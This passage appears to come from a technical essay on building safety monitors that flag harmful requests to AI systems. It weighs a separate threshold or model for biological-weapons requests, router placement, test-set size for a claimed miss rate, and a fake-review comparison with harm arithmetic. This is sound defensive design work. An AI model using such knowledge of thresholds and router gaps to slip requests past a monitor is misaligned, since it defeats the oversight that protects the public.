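The builder should therefore give biological weapons requests their own threshold, but they may not need their own model. With few real examples, a sensible start is a model trained on related harms, with a separate output or question for biological weapons. A specialist model should replace it only if it does better on the same test cases at the same false-positive rate. A router or low-compute first stage should come before the model only if tests show that nearly all the weapons requests reach the model. Those tests need about 300 varied cases to support a claimed miss rate under 1%, and most of the cases would probably have to be synthetic.

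If the rare type is requests for fake product reviews, and missing one does no more harm than missing a common type, the same change prevents 26 units of harm and allows 120. The builder should keep the single monitor and its frequency weights, and perhaps add examples of fake reviews to the training data if this doesn't lower recall on other types. A separate threshold would prevent more harm than it allowed only if each missed request for fake reviews did more than about 4.5 times the harm of a common miss.
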